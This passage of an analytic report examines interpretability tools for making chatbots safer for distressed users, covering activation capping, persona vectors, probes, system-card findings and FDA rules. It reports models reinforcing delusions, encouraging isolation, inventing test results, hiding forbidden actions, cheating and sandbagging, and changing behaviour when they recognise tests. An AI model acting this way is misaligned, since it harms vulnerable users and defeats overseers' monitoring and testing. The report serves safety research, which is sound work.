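The researchers then asked what in the messages moved the models. They converted about 15,000 user messages per model into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The summaries accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Messages that preceded low positions included emotional disclosures, such as a user describing how badly their hands shook in a pottery class, and demands that the model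 reflect on its own nature. Requests for checklists and technical explanations preceded high positions.

A model's position seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position. "Drift" may therefore suggest a slower, more cumulative process than the one observed. Some of the message's predictive power may come just from distinguishing coding questions from personal confessions. But the latest message also reflects the earlier conversation, since someone who has spent an hour confiding in a chatbot writes differently from someone who has just arrived.

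The result also suggests that a developer could get part of the same warning from the text alone. A classifier that detected emotional disclosure could predict the model's position on the axis quite well. Reading the model's activations would be worth the extra work if it showed which of two conversations with equally worrying text was about to lead to a bad response.

Models may be less stable when coding than these short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations as coding agents in long sessions. Some drifted substantially from the assistant character, and summarising the earlier part of the session to save space did not reliably reset them. The study judged drift by the models' behaviour, not their activations, so its results aren't directly comparable with positions on the axis, but they do show that drift of some kind is not limited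 to small or open models.

### Does a model that has drifted do more harm?

A chatbot probably should sound different when someone describes a bereavement than when they ask for help with a spreadsheet, so distance from the assistant isn't harmful in itself. Lu and colleagues tested whether this distance predicts harm. They combined the 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges, and measured the model's position in each. They then followed every opening with each of 440 harmful requests, such as a request for advice on running a ransomware attack.

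The further the model was from the assistant end after the opening, the more often it gave a harmful answer to the next request. The correlation was moderate ($|r|$ between 0.39 and 0.52), so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave one. Among models far from that end, the particular role made a large difference. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more harmful.

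A reading close to the assistant end is therefore fairly reassuring about requests of this kind, while a reading far from it is ambiguous. The experiment used role-play prompts and requests for plainly dangerous help. The correlation may be stronger or weaker for very different requests, such as those from a lonely user who wants to be told that their family doesn't understand them. The axis also might not detect harmful answers given in the assistant's normal voice, such as calm, well-organised but wrong advice about stopping a medication.

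### Activation capping

Activation capping keeps one measured component of a model's activations within a set range while it responds. Lu and colleagues set a lower limit, $\tau$, on the projection onto the Assistant Axis and applied the rule

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0),$$

with $v$ scaled to a length of 1. Suppose the limit is 5. If the projection is 2, then $\min(2 - 5, 0) = -3$, so the software adds 3 units along $v$ and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is 7, then $\min(7 - 5, 0) = 0$ and nothing changes. Everything in the activation that is at right angles to $v$ stays as it was.

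The simpler method of steering adds the same amount every time, whether or not the model has drifted.

| Projection before | After adding 3 every time | After capping with a floor of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | 7 |

The name is a little confusing because a cap is usually an upper limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which adapts the method to stop models from exploiting flaws in how their work is scored, uses "cap" only for an upper limit and "floor" for a lower one.

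Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama and had to apply it at several layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. They set the floor at about the default assistant's average position. Many ordinary replies must fall below that average, so capping at this level probably adjusts some conversations in which nothing has gone wrong.

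To measure the effect on safety, the researchers used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to help with a harmful request, and then made the request. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, reports roughly 50% in its summary. Scores on four tests of general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence did not fall overall.

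Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time across the three original models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the researchers made the same requests without assigning a character. If capping removed 60% of the harmful answers from rates like these, 26% to 35% of all answers would still be harmful. That is an impressive reduction for such a small change to the model, but the remaining rate is too high to be considered safe.

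The researchers also chose their settings by comparing results on these same tests, which tends to make the chosen settings look better than they will on new data. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found this problem with steering that adds a fixed vector. Across four models and seven behaviours, Raj selected settings that kept the loss of capability within a limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the selected settings both kept their effect and stayed within the limit on new data. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. Capping changes the activations less often and may work more reliably on new data, but a company would have to check this for its own model.

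### Three conversations with simulated users in distress

The evidence closest to use by vulnerable people comes from a few case studies in which a person or another model played the user. Lu and colleagues then replayed each conversation with the same user messages and capping switched on.

One simulated user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness. Qwen responded cautiously at first. As the user kept pressing, its position on the axis fell, and it began to treat the user as a pioneer, even after the user mentioned worried relatives. With capping, Qwen discussed AI consciousness in a more measured way and did not reinforce the delusion.

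Another user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and then gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen presented itself as a companion who would always be there, supported the user's plan to cut off contact and missed a possible reference to suicide. The capped version was still supportive but encouraged contact with others. In the third conversation, a user grew attached to Llama and eventually spoke of leaving the world behind. Uncapped, Llama endorsed the idea, but with capping it identified the messages as signs of serious distress.

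Families and clinicians have described these failures, and strikingly, one adjustment improved all three conversations. The evidence is still very thin. Even three successes in a random sample of three would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, because $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$. These conversations were not a random sample, and the researchers had used the case studies to check that their chosen setting worked consistently.

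Replaying fixed messages also leaves out the user's reaction. A real person who got a more careful reply might have calmed down, or might have felt rejected and pushed harder. Lu and colleagues found that the replayed conversations still flowed reasonably well, but we can't infer from that how someone in crisis would have answered. They don't claim that the capped replies are the best way to respond to a person at risk, a question they say is beyond the scope of their work. Their reported result includes no clinician ratings of the replies.

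None of the three models was a frontier model when the paper came out. They also answered without the step-by-step reasoning that many current models use. The researchers switched it off in Qwen, and the other two weren't trained to do it. A reasoning model might detect a user's distress while working out its reply, or its reasoning might lead it into the role. Lu and colleagues want others to repeat the work on reasoning models and with real people instead of simulated users.

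They describe adding capping to commercial products as an open challenge. Anyone can try it in Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026), a demonstration that runs ordinary and capped versions of Llama side by side. Its examples include a conversation about isolation. Anthropic warns vulnerable people not to view the demonstration because some of its content refers to self-harm.

### Measuring particular traits

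The Assistant Axis can show that a model has moved away from its default character, but not what it has moved towards. A persona vector is more specific because it is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to one trait, such as sycophancy. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 and used them to detect when further training had changed a model's character and to steer models towards or away from a trait.

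Karny and colleagues measured traits using persona vectors, which they derived from opposite instructions. A developer worried about flattery could track the sycophancy vector during a conversation, which would be a more useful warning than knowing only that the model had become less like the assistant.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits in two small open models. Seventeen were traits a clinician might show, including empathy, excessive validation and premature reassurance. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven as desirable and ten as undesirable. Without steering, both models strongly showed six of the seven desirable traits, and neither showed any of the undesirable ones by default.

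That is a good start, but the researchers scored single replies, and the conversations simulated by Lu and colleagues also began well. Zeng and colleagues could bring out styles such as premature reassurance and inappropriate intimacy by adding vectors for undesirable traits. The models could evidently still respond in these styles, though this doesn't show that a distressed user would trigger them. One of the two models also served as the judge for both. Zeng and colleagues conclude that persona vectors are more useful for investigating how a model's behaviour is organised than for controlling it.

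### Showing the readings to users

A developer who can read a model's traits from its activations could also show them to users. Karny and colleagues tested this in *Neural Transparency*, the study in which people misjudged eleven of fifteen traits. Each of the 80 participants designed a chatbot for emotional support. Before talking to their chatbots, about half saw a circular chart of the traits predicted from the model's activations.

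People tended to overestimate their chatbots' honesty and empathy and underestimate their sycophancy, so they could have learned from the chart. Those who saw it rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. But they did not revise their instructions more often than people who did not see it, their chatbots ended up with much the same personalities, and they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They did trust their chatbots more (5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13), but this difference is uncertain because trust did not rise significantly more during the session in one group than in the other.

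A chart that raises trust without improving choices could be worse for vulnerable users than no chart. The readings also varied in quality. In the researchers' checks, the empathy score closely tracked the level of empathy they had asked for, but the sycophancy score tracked its requested level only moderately well, and the score for hallucination (made-up information) tracked poorly.

The same team's next study had better results. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) asked 246 people to talk to a chatbot for ten minutes and then rate six of its traits. Some saw no chart, some saw a chart based only on the chatbot's instructions, and some saw one that changed after every message. People with either chart gave ratings closer to the internal readings, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the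 changing chart worked better than the fixed one. People with no chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, but not more accurate.

However, the study measured participants' accuracy against the same readings the charts displayed. One participant with the changing chart ignored it and judged the chatbot from its replies, calling it "very kind and empathetic". The internal score for empathy was negative on every turn, so the study counted this as a large error. The score may have detected a coldness that the wording concealed, but it is at least as likely that it measures something other than what people mean by empathy. Independent raters would have to read the replies to find out. The researchers validated the scores against instructions written to produce a given level of each trait, not against people's judgments of the conversations.

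There are few other attempts to learn from. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) reviews only three interfaces for lay users, and two of those come from this team. A user in crisis might misread even an accurate chart. A man in a manic episode, for example, could take a low sycophancy score as proof that the chatbot's praise for his business plan is sincere. Karny and colleagues recommend separate studies with adolescents and people with mental health problems. Until those exist, it seems safer to send the readings to the developer.

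### Why a gauge is not an explanation

Someone who thinks mechanistic understanding is necessary could welcome these findings as a sign that it is achievable. Anthropic calls the Assistant Axis "an early step toward mechanistically understanding and controlling" a model's character. The work is an advance over looking only at text, since the researchers changed something inside the model and its behaviour changed as they had predicted.

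But Lu and colleagues did not need to know how the model produces the behaviour. The axis is a difference between two averages, and it doesn't show which computations move the model when a user mentions suicide, or why angel and demon personas at the same distance along it behave so differently. The researchers learned from running conversations that emotional disclosure causes drift. With mechanistic understanding, they could have predicted this, along with the effects of kinds of conversation that nobody has simulated yet.

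The axis also isn't a unique representation of the assistant inside the model. *Many Are My Names* (2026) constructs a similar direction to measure shifts between the assistant and role-play, and explicitly treats it as a measuring scale rather than the one true direction for the assistant's character.

A direction inside a model can detect a trait accurately and still have the opposite of the expected effect when used to control that trait. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied directions within parts of three open models, built like persona vectors from differences between average activations. Some of these directions detected a trait in a text very well, yet adding them made the model show less of the trait. A developer who tried to reduce sycophancy by subtracting such a direction would make the chatbot flatter people more.

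Torop and colleagues could often identify the inverted directions from their effect on later parts of the model, without generating any replies. Reversing those directions improved an existing steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. This shows how knowing more about a model's internals can reduce trial and error. Still, they knew that the directions were inverted, and that the fix worked, only because they had checked the model's outputs.

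The value of the Assistant Axis also rests on tests of what models said after researchers pushed or capped their activations, and a developer who wanted to rely on it would need more such tests. CAST showed that correcting a reading does not necessarily help the patient. Capping forces a reading to stay in its normal range, so a normal reading in a capped model is not evidence that its users are safer. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026), which reads depression-related language from activations, also calls for separate safety evaluation before anyone uses such methods in mental health settings.

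Correcting drift may not require access to activations. In *ContextEcho*, inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens into the conversation moved all 23 models back towards the assistant's usual manner. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) tested written reminders in simulated conversations where the chatbot had to keep up an assigned character. Repeating the full description of the character, or asking the chatbot to reflect on it, slowed the drift by 22% to 38%. Specific instructions about behaviour, sent only when a drift score crossed a threshold, slowed it by 87%. Neither study involved distressed users, but Shimgekar and colleagues also reversed the rise in delusion-related language by giving the chatbot a score calculated from the text.

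A developer could compare these approaches by running the same simulated crises with no correction, with written reminders and with capping. The simulated users would respond freely, and clinicians would rate the conversations without knowing which approach was used in each. If capping prevented failures that the reminders did not, that would be a strong reason to use it, even though nobody could yet explain why it worked.

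## Interpretability findings as evidence for releasing a model

A company with promising measurements from inside its chatbot still has to decide how much weight to give them when considering release. The possible harm and benefit determine how sure the company must be that the chatbot is safe enough, and an internal finding changes the decision only if it moves the company's confidence across that threshold. For example, engineers could learn something about how the model represents grief without giving the company a reason to decide differently.

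How far a finding can move the company's confidence depends on its use.

| Use | Example | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting what to test | Activations shift when users mention lying awake, so engineers simulate more late-night conversations | A hint worth checking |
| Diagnosing a known failure | The chatbot sometimes replies in the wrong language, and engineers look for the reason | A cause they can confirm by changing it |
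| Monitoring in use | Software flags conversations in which a measure of sycophancy rises | Known rates of misses and false alarms |
| Certifying that a failure is absent | Engineers find nothing that would make the chatbot encourage self-harm, and conclude that it won't | Good reason to think they would have found it |

If an interpretability finding gives testers a false hint, they lose some time. Engineers who get a diagnosis wrong will usually find out, because the failure continues after they fix the supposed cause. A monitor that misses half of all failures can still be worth running, as long as nobody assumes that every unflagged conversation is safe.

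Certification is much harder because the evidence is that engineers looked for problems and found none. They may have examined the wrong layer or used a tool that can't detect the relevant concept. Barez and colleagues' warning about a team that has examined 30% of a model's computations applies here. With an open-ended chatbot, the engineers also can't list in advance every mechanism that might matter. Yet certification is essential to the argument for necessity, which is that mechanistic understanding can give grounds for confidence that testing can't.

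### Tracing a fault to its cause

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, reporting the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, was the company's first to draw on mechanistic interpretability. Later cards use it more heavily, and some of the best results are diagnoses of model behavior.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they investigated this with a tool that turns activations into text. They made two extra copies of the model. One copy, the verbalizer, writes a short description of an activation $h$. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation,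 producing $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$, and the researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 1 would mean perfect reconstruction. The versions in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions left out 20% to 40% of the variation.

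In one of the conversations where the language switched, which involved suicide and self-harm, the user wrote in English and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on Russian as the user's first language. The user's message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The descriptions eventually led them to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

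This is good evidence that examining a model's internals can help with a failure that would matter a great deal to a person in crisis. The failure was already visible in the model's replies. Engineers might have found the faulty data by searching for prompts paired with replies in a different language, but they would have had to think of that search first.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives a second example, involving made-up results. An early version rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that its second strategy "wins decisively" in test runs, though it had no way to run code. The conversation alone shows that the claim was false. The activation descriptions added evidence that the model represented the claim as invented, which would distinguish it from an honest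 mistake and might call for a different fix. When ChatGPT gave a man the false impression that it had reported his complaint, OpenAI could have asked whether its own model represented the report as invented.

OpenAI has also used internal features to study where bad behaviour comes from. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice in one narrow area, such as health, and found that it then gave malicious answers in unrelated conversations. They traced much of the change to a feature associated with morally dubious characters. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this feature and better when they suppressed it, which supported the diagnosis. In some cases the feature became more active before their ordinary test detected any misalignment. That is a good reason to monitor the feature during training, but the researchers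 had created the fault themselves, and the study was not part of a decision to release a model.

### Signs that the model recognises a test

Internal findings may be most useful to a release decision when they show how far to trust the company's behavioural tests. Sonnet 4.5 is an early example. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic found features that became active when the model read emails meant to tempt it into blackmail. These features seemed to represent that the scenario was artificial. When researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned testing much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more.

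That experiment examined how much worse the model might behave if it did not recognise the test, which is what a company needs to know. Even with the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, which gave Anthropic a reason to release it. The result may not hold for other models. Similar steering on another model also reduced talk of testing but had little effect on how often it misbehaved.

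A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often the activation descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness. They did so in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned being tested, and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark. The figure was below 1% in real conversations whose users had agreed to share them. Nobody can check these percentages against what the model actually believed, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they fell when researchers rewrote a test to be more realistic, as they should if the method works.

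The Mythos 5.1 card contains the closest published case to a vulnerable user. In a simulated conversation covering many months, a user became heavily dependent on the model for emotional support. The model responded well, refusing to make major life decisions for the user and repeatedly encouraging them to turn to a therapist and people they knew. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but descriptions of the model's activations included phrases such as "reward-model scoring example".

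The descriptions were accurate, since the user was simulated and the conversation was part of an audit. They don't show that the model would have treated a real person worse, but they make its good conduct weaker evidence of how it would treat real people than it would seem from the transcript alone. A company could respond by rewriting its simulated crises until such signs are as rare as they are in real conversations, then testing the model again.

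By November 2026, signs of evaluation awareness were more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which reports that evaluation awareness seemed to influence a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, then a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10, and transcripts scoring 6 or more were counted.

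Suppose a chatbot company found the same percentage in its own tests and excluded the affected conversations. Its 3,000 clean test conversations would fall to 1,710, and the upper bound on the rate of serious failures would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 570. The interpretability finding could then change the company's decision if the highest failure rate it would accept lay between those two rates.

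The calculation assumes that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the size or direction of the awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because outside evidence is mixed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered an obvious chance to cheat. The model took a shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The experiment took only a couple of days and covers one environment, but it measured the effect directly, without looking at any activations.

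Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. All six models they compared did worse as agents in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did change its performance significantly. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted performance in opposite directions.

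A measurement showing only that a model recognises a test doesn't show what the model takes the test to be measuring. A model that treats a simulated crisis as a test of warmth may reply quite differently from one that treats it as a test of caution, and a company would want to know which applies to its chatbot. Activation descriptions might reveal this because they can convey more than a single score, but the company would still need to run the conversation with different framings to measure the effect on its replies.

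### Monitoring with readable features or simple probes

Anthropic has also used measurements of a model's internal activity to search large numbers of training transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), describes software that flagged transcripts in which a feature was in the top 1% of its activity. Some of these contained strategic manipulation or attempts to bypass security. The flags help people choose which transcripts to read, but their number doesn't measure how common the behaviour is, because a rule like this always flags some transcripts.

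The features in such work usually come from a sparse autoencoder. This tool approximates each activation as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and $a_i$ is how active that direction is. Training forces nearly all the $a_i$ to be zero for any one activation. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction most strongly and give it a label, such as "deception" or "chocolate". The hope is that a few readable features will replace thousands of neurons that each respond to several unrelated things.

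In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Their paper, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. The probe was nearly perfect, even on messages unlike those used for training. A single autoencoder feature did much worse. A combination of about twenty features fit the training data well but was clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar messages. Autoencoders trained on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to give this line of research a lower priority.

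Detecting suicidal intent is a similar task, so a company building a crisis monitor should probably start with a probe. Like the classifier that detected the planted trigger for insecure code, a probe doesn't require an explanation of how the model produces its reply. On this task, a probe worked better for monitoring even though it offers less understanding of the model.

One test can't show that sparse autoencoders are useless. A probe detects only what its designers chose to look for, whereas an autoencoder can reveal a feature nobody had thought of. Smith and colleagues themselves found autoencoders useful for spotting flaws in their data. Autoencoders are therefore better suited to suggesting tests than to monitoring for a known problem.

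In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe probes for detecting attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks, and say the work informed a version now running in products. They found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones, and designed new ones to handle long inputs. Anyone monitoring a chatbot for gradual harm over hundreds of messages would face the same difficulty. Activation descriptions are not yet a realistic alternative. Anthropic says its tool writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, which makes it too expensive to run over every token of a long transcript.

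For certification, the worst problem with sparse autoencoders is that they leave out some of the information in a model's activations. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with approximations from an autoencoder that had 16 million features. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so they clearly depended on information the autoencoder had dropped. If the mechanism that leads a chatbot to endorse a delusion lies partly in that missing information, engineers could examine every feature and find nothing wrong.

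Sharkey and colleagues' *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that the features researchers find depend on choices such as how many features they allow. These features describe a model's activations but don't explain the computation that connects them. Researchers also rarely know the correct interpretation in advance, so they have trouble telling it from a plausible but false one.

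The activation descriptions of 2026 improve on some of this because they are not restricted to a fixed list of features and people can read them without special training. Researchers can also test them by intervention. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and used the difference to steer the model, the rhyme changed about half the time.

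But nothing in the training requires the descriptions to be true. One description of that rhyme quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Invented details usually fit the general theme, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be right, so the researchers read for themes and check them by other methods. This is sensible when looking for leads, but a company can't rely on themes to determine whether its chatbot will fail one suicidal user in 100,000.

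### Did any of this change a release?

Interpretability's clearest formal role so far was in a decision about internal use of a model, not its public release. According to *Section 4a*, from the same summary, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing, involving its interpretability researchers, before its staff could use Mythos Preview in agentic tools.

The main findings on Claude models compare as follows.

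| Model | Finding from inside | Evidence from behaviour | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Features for artificial scenarios | Suppressing them sometimes increased misbehaviour | Release went ahead, since the model still compared well with earlier ones |
| Opus 4.6, early version | Fixation on the user's supposed first language | Altered prompts and faulty training data supported it | Researchers found the cause |
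| Mythos Preview | Features for concealment during forbidden actions | Steering emotional features changed the rate of destructive actions | Interpretability staff took part in testing before internal use |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the model represented reckless actions as wrong | Tests showed the actions, but not whether the model knew | Release went ahead |
| Mythos 5.1, early version | Unspoken awareness of grading and of fabrication | Transcripts confirmed the fabrication | Anthropic saw no significant misalignment |
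| Mythos 5.2 | Test awareness affecting choices in 43% of audit transcripts | Little or no estimate of the effect | Release went ahead |

In one counterintuitive finding about Mythos Preview, strengthening features for positive emotions increased destructive actions, while strengthening those for negative emotions reduced them. Trying to make the model safer by making it more cheerful would therefore have made things worse. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), notes that nearly all of the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions.

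None of these findings seems to have stopped a public release. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took destructive actions while its internals indicated that it was aware they were transgressive. Anthropic later raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but it attributed the change to how its models had behaved in incidents during cybersecurity tests.

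This could mean that the internal findings deserved little weight, or that the company gave them too little. It is hard to tell which, because Anthropic has not said what internal finding would make it delay a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz thinks the resulting decisions are mostly good, but the 43% figure for evaluation awareness would have been much more useful to a company that had decided beforehand what to do if it reached 40%.

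The evidence is thinner still on mental health and child safety. The Mythos 5.1 card covers suicide, self-harm, disordered eating and child safety in its safeguards chapter, which assesses how the model handles requests. The analysis of activations is in a separate chapter on alignment. The reply in Russian and the dependent user are useful examples, but they came up during work on other problems. An obvious next step is to apply the same tools to the suicide and self-harm tests, for instance to check whether the model represents the simulated users as simulations.

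### A blind search for a hidden objective

Researchers can find out how often an internal audit misses a fault by planting one and asking people who don't know about it to look. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 false beliefs about reward models, the software that scores a model's replies during training. One such belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to do whatever it thought reward models would score highly, and to avoid admitting this. The model ended up with dozens of odd habits and one hidden motive behind them.

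Four teams had three days to investigate. Three had the training data and the model's weights, so they could examine its activations. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, as a customer would. The first three teams found the objective using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, probing conversations and searches of the training data, while the fourth team did not find it.

The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the interpretability tools, so interpretability alone may not explain the difference. The data contained documents describing the reward models' supposed preferences, and Anthropic has since acknowledged that the interpretability tools helped in these experiments by leading auditors back to that data. A real chatbot might have a harmful tendency without any such documents in its training data.

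In 2026 Anthropic therefore repeated the exercise with an automated auditor that could not see the training data. The auditor found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with activation descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. That is a large improvement on a hard task, and it would be very useful to someone looking for leads.

It is much less use for certification. Let $f$ be the company's initial probability that its model has a serious hidden fault, and $d$ the chance that an audit would find the fault if it existed. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

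$$\frac{f(1-d)}{f(1-d) + (1-f)}.$$

Starting from a probability of 10%, a clean audit has the following effect.

| Chance of finding a real fault | Probability of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

An audit with a 15% success rate barely changes the company's position. The 75% in the middle row comes from three of four teams succeeding, a sample so small that the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Twenty runs of the automated auditor would have a lower chance of success than the roughly 96% expected from independent attempts, because every run would use the same tool and miss whatever that tool can't describe.

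These experiments also included only a model with a hidden objective, so they don't measure how often auditors would wrongly suspect a harmless one. A later exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), mixed normal models with models that researchers had trained to underperform on purpose, and the auditors could not reliably tell them apart. A company that acted on every suspicion might delay the release of a safe chatbot.

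A planted objective may also be easier to find than the failures that matter most to vulnerable users. The model in the audit put chocolate in recipes and asked for tips, which gave investigators plenty of clues. They would have very few if a chatbot reinforced a delusion in one conversation out of 10,000, and there may be no single objective behind that failure for them to find.

This is why companies use several kinds of evidence to argue that a model has no hidden problems. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists four grounds for thinking that the company has not missed severe, pervasive misalignment: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately bad training, the details of how it trained the models the report covers, and the alignment assessment, which is where internal evidence would enter. It also lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation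 awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. Anthropic is arguing that a fault is unlikely given everything it knows, and does not claim to understand the model completely.

### Amodei and Nanda on what to expect

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes that interpretability will eventually work like a medical scan that could reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct any problems, and scan it again. Amodei wanted Anthropic to get to where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but worried that very powerful models might arrive first. He also argues that opacity keeps AI out of some high-stakes work because developers can't set firm limits on what a model will do, and a few mistakes could do great harm.

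Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, responded within weeks with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda doubts that any current method of studying behaviour or internals will detect deception in advanced systems with high reliability. The tools introduce their own errors, and researchers have no good way to show that they have missed nothing. Nanda still favours the research because an imperfect view of a model's internals usefully adds to other imperfect safeguards. Later that year, Nanda's team said it was shifting from the goal of fully reverse-engineering models towards practical problems on which it could measure progress.

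Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest. Amodei aims to detect most problems, not all, and Nanda thinks looking inside models is worthwhile. They differ on whether an inspection that finds no problems could ever be good grounds for confidence. The evidence so far favours Nanda. Success rates of 12% to 15% at finding a planted objective are far from reliable, although tests with one small model and an automated auditor are a poor measure of how fast the field is moving.

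Nanda is mainly concerned with models that deceive people, whereas a chatbot that flatters a manic user may be hiding nothing. If so, there is one less obstacle to finding the problem by examining the model's internals, but the problem is also easier to find by testing the model's behavior.

An extra safeguard helps only if it catches failures that the others miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of serious faults, and an internal audit finds 15% of all serious faults. If the two are independent, 8.5% of faults get past both. If the audit finds only faults that the tests also catch, 10% still get through, and if it finds all the ones they miss, none do. A company with limited time should therefore use internal methods where it has a specific reason to distrust its tests. For a chatbot that people use in a crisis, the strongest such reason at present is that the model may treat simulated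 patients differently from real ones.

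## What regulators require before and after release

American and European rules on chatbots mostly require tests, warnings and emergency plans. None of the main ones requires developers to understand how their models work internally. The rules vary widely in which products they cover, and the most demanding ones often don't apply to the chatbots that people in distress use.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not even draft guidance, and the FDA left open whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion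 Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents came years later.

### Two axes of risk

The most detailed account of the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared. The FDA suggests scoring each function of a device on two axes: how independently it acts, and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving neutral information, to directing the user to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting entirely alone.

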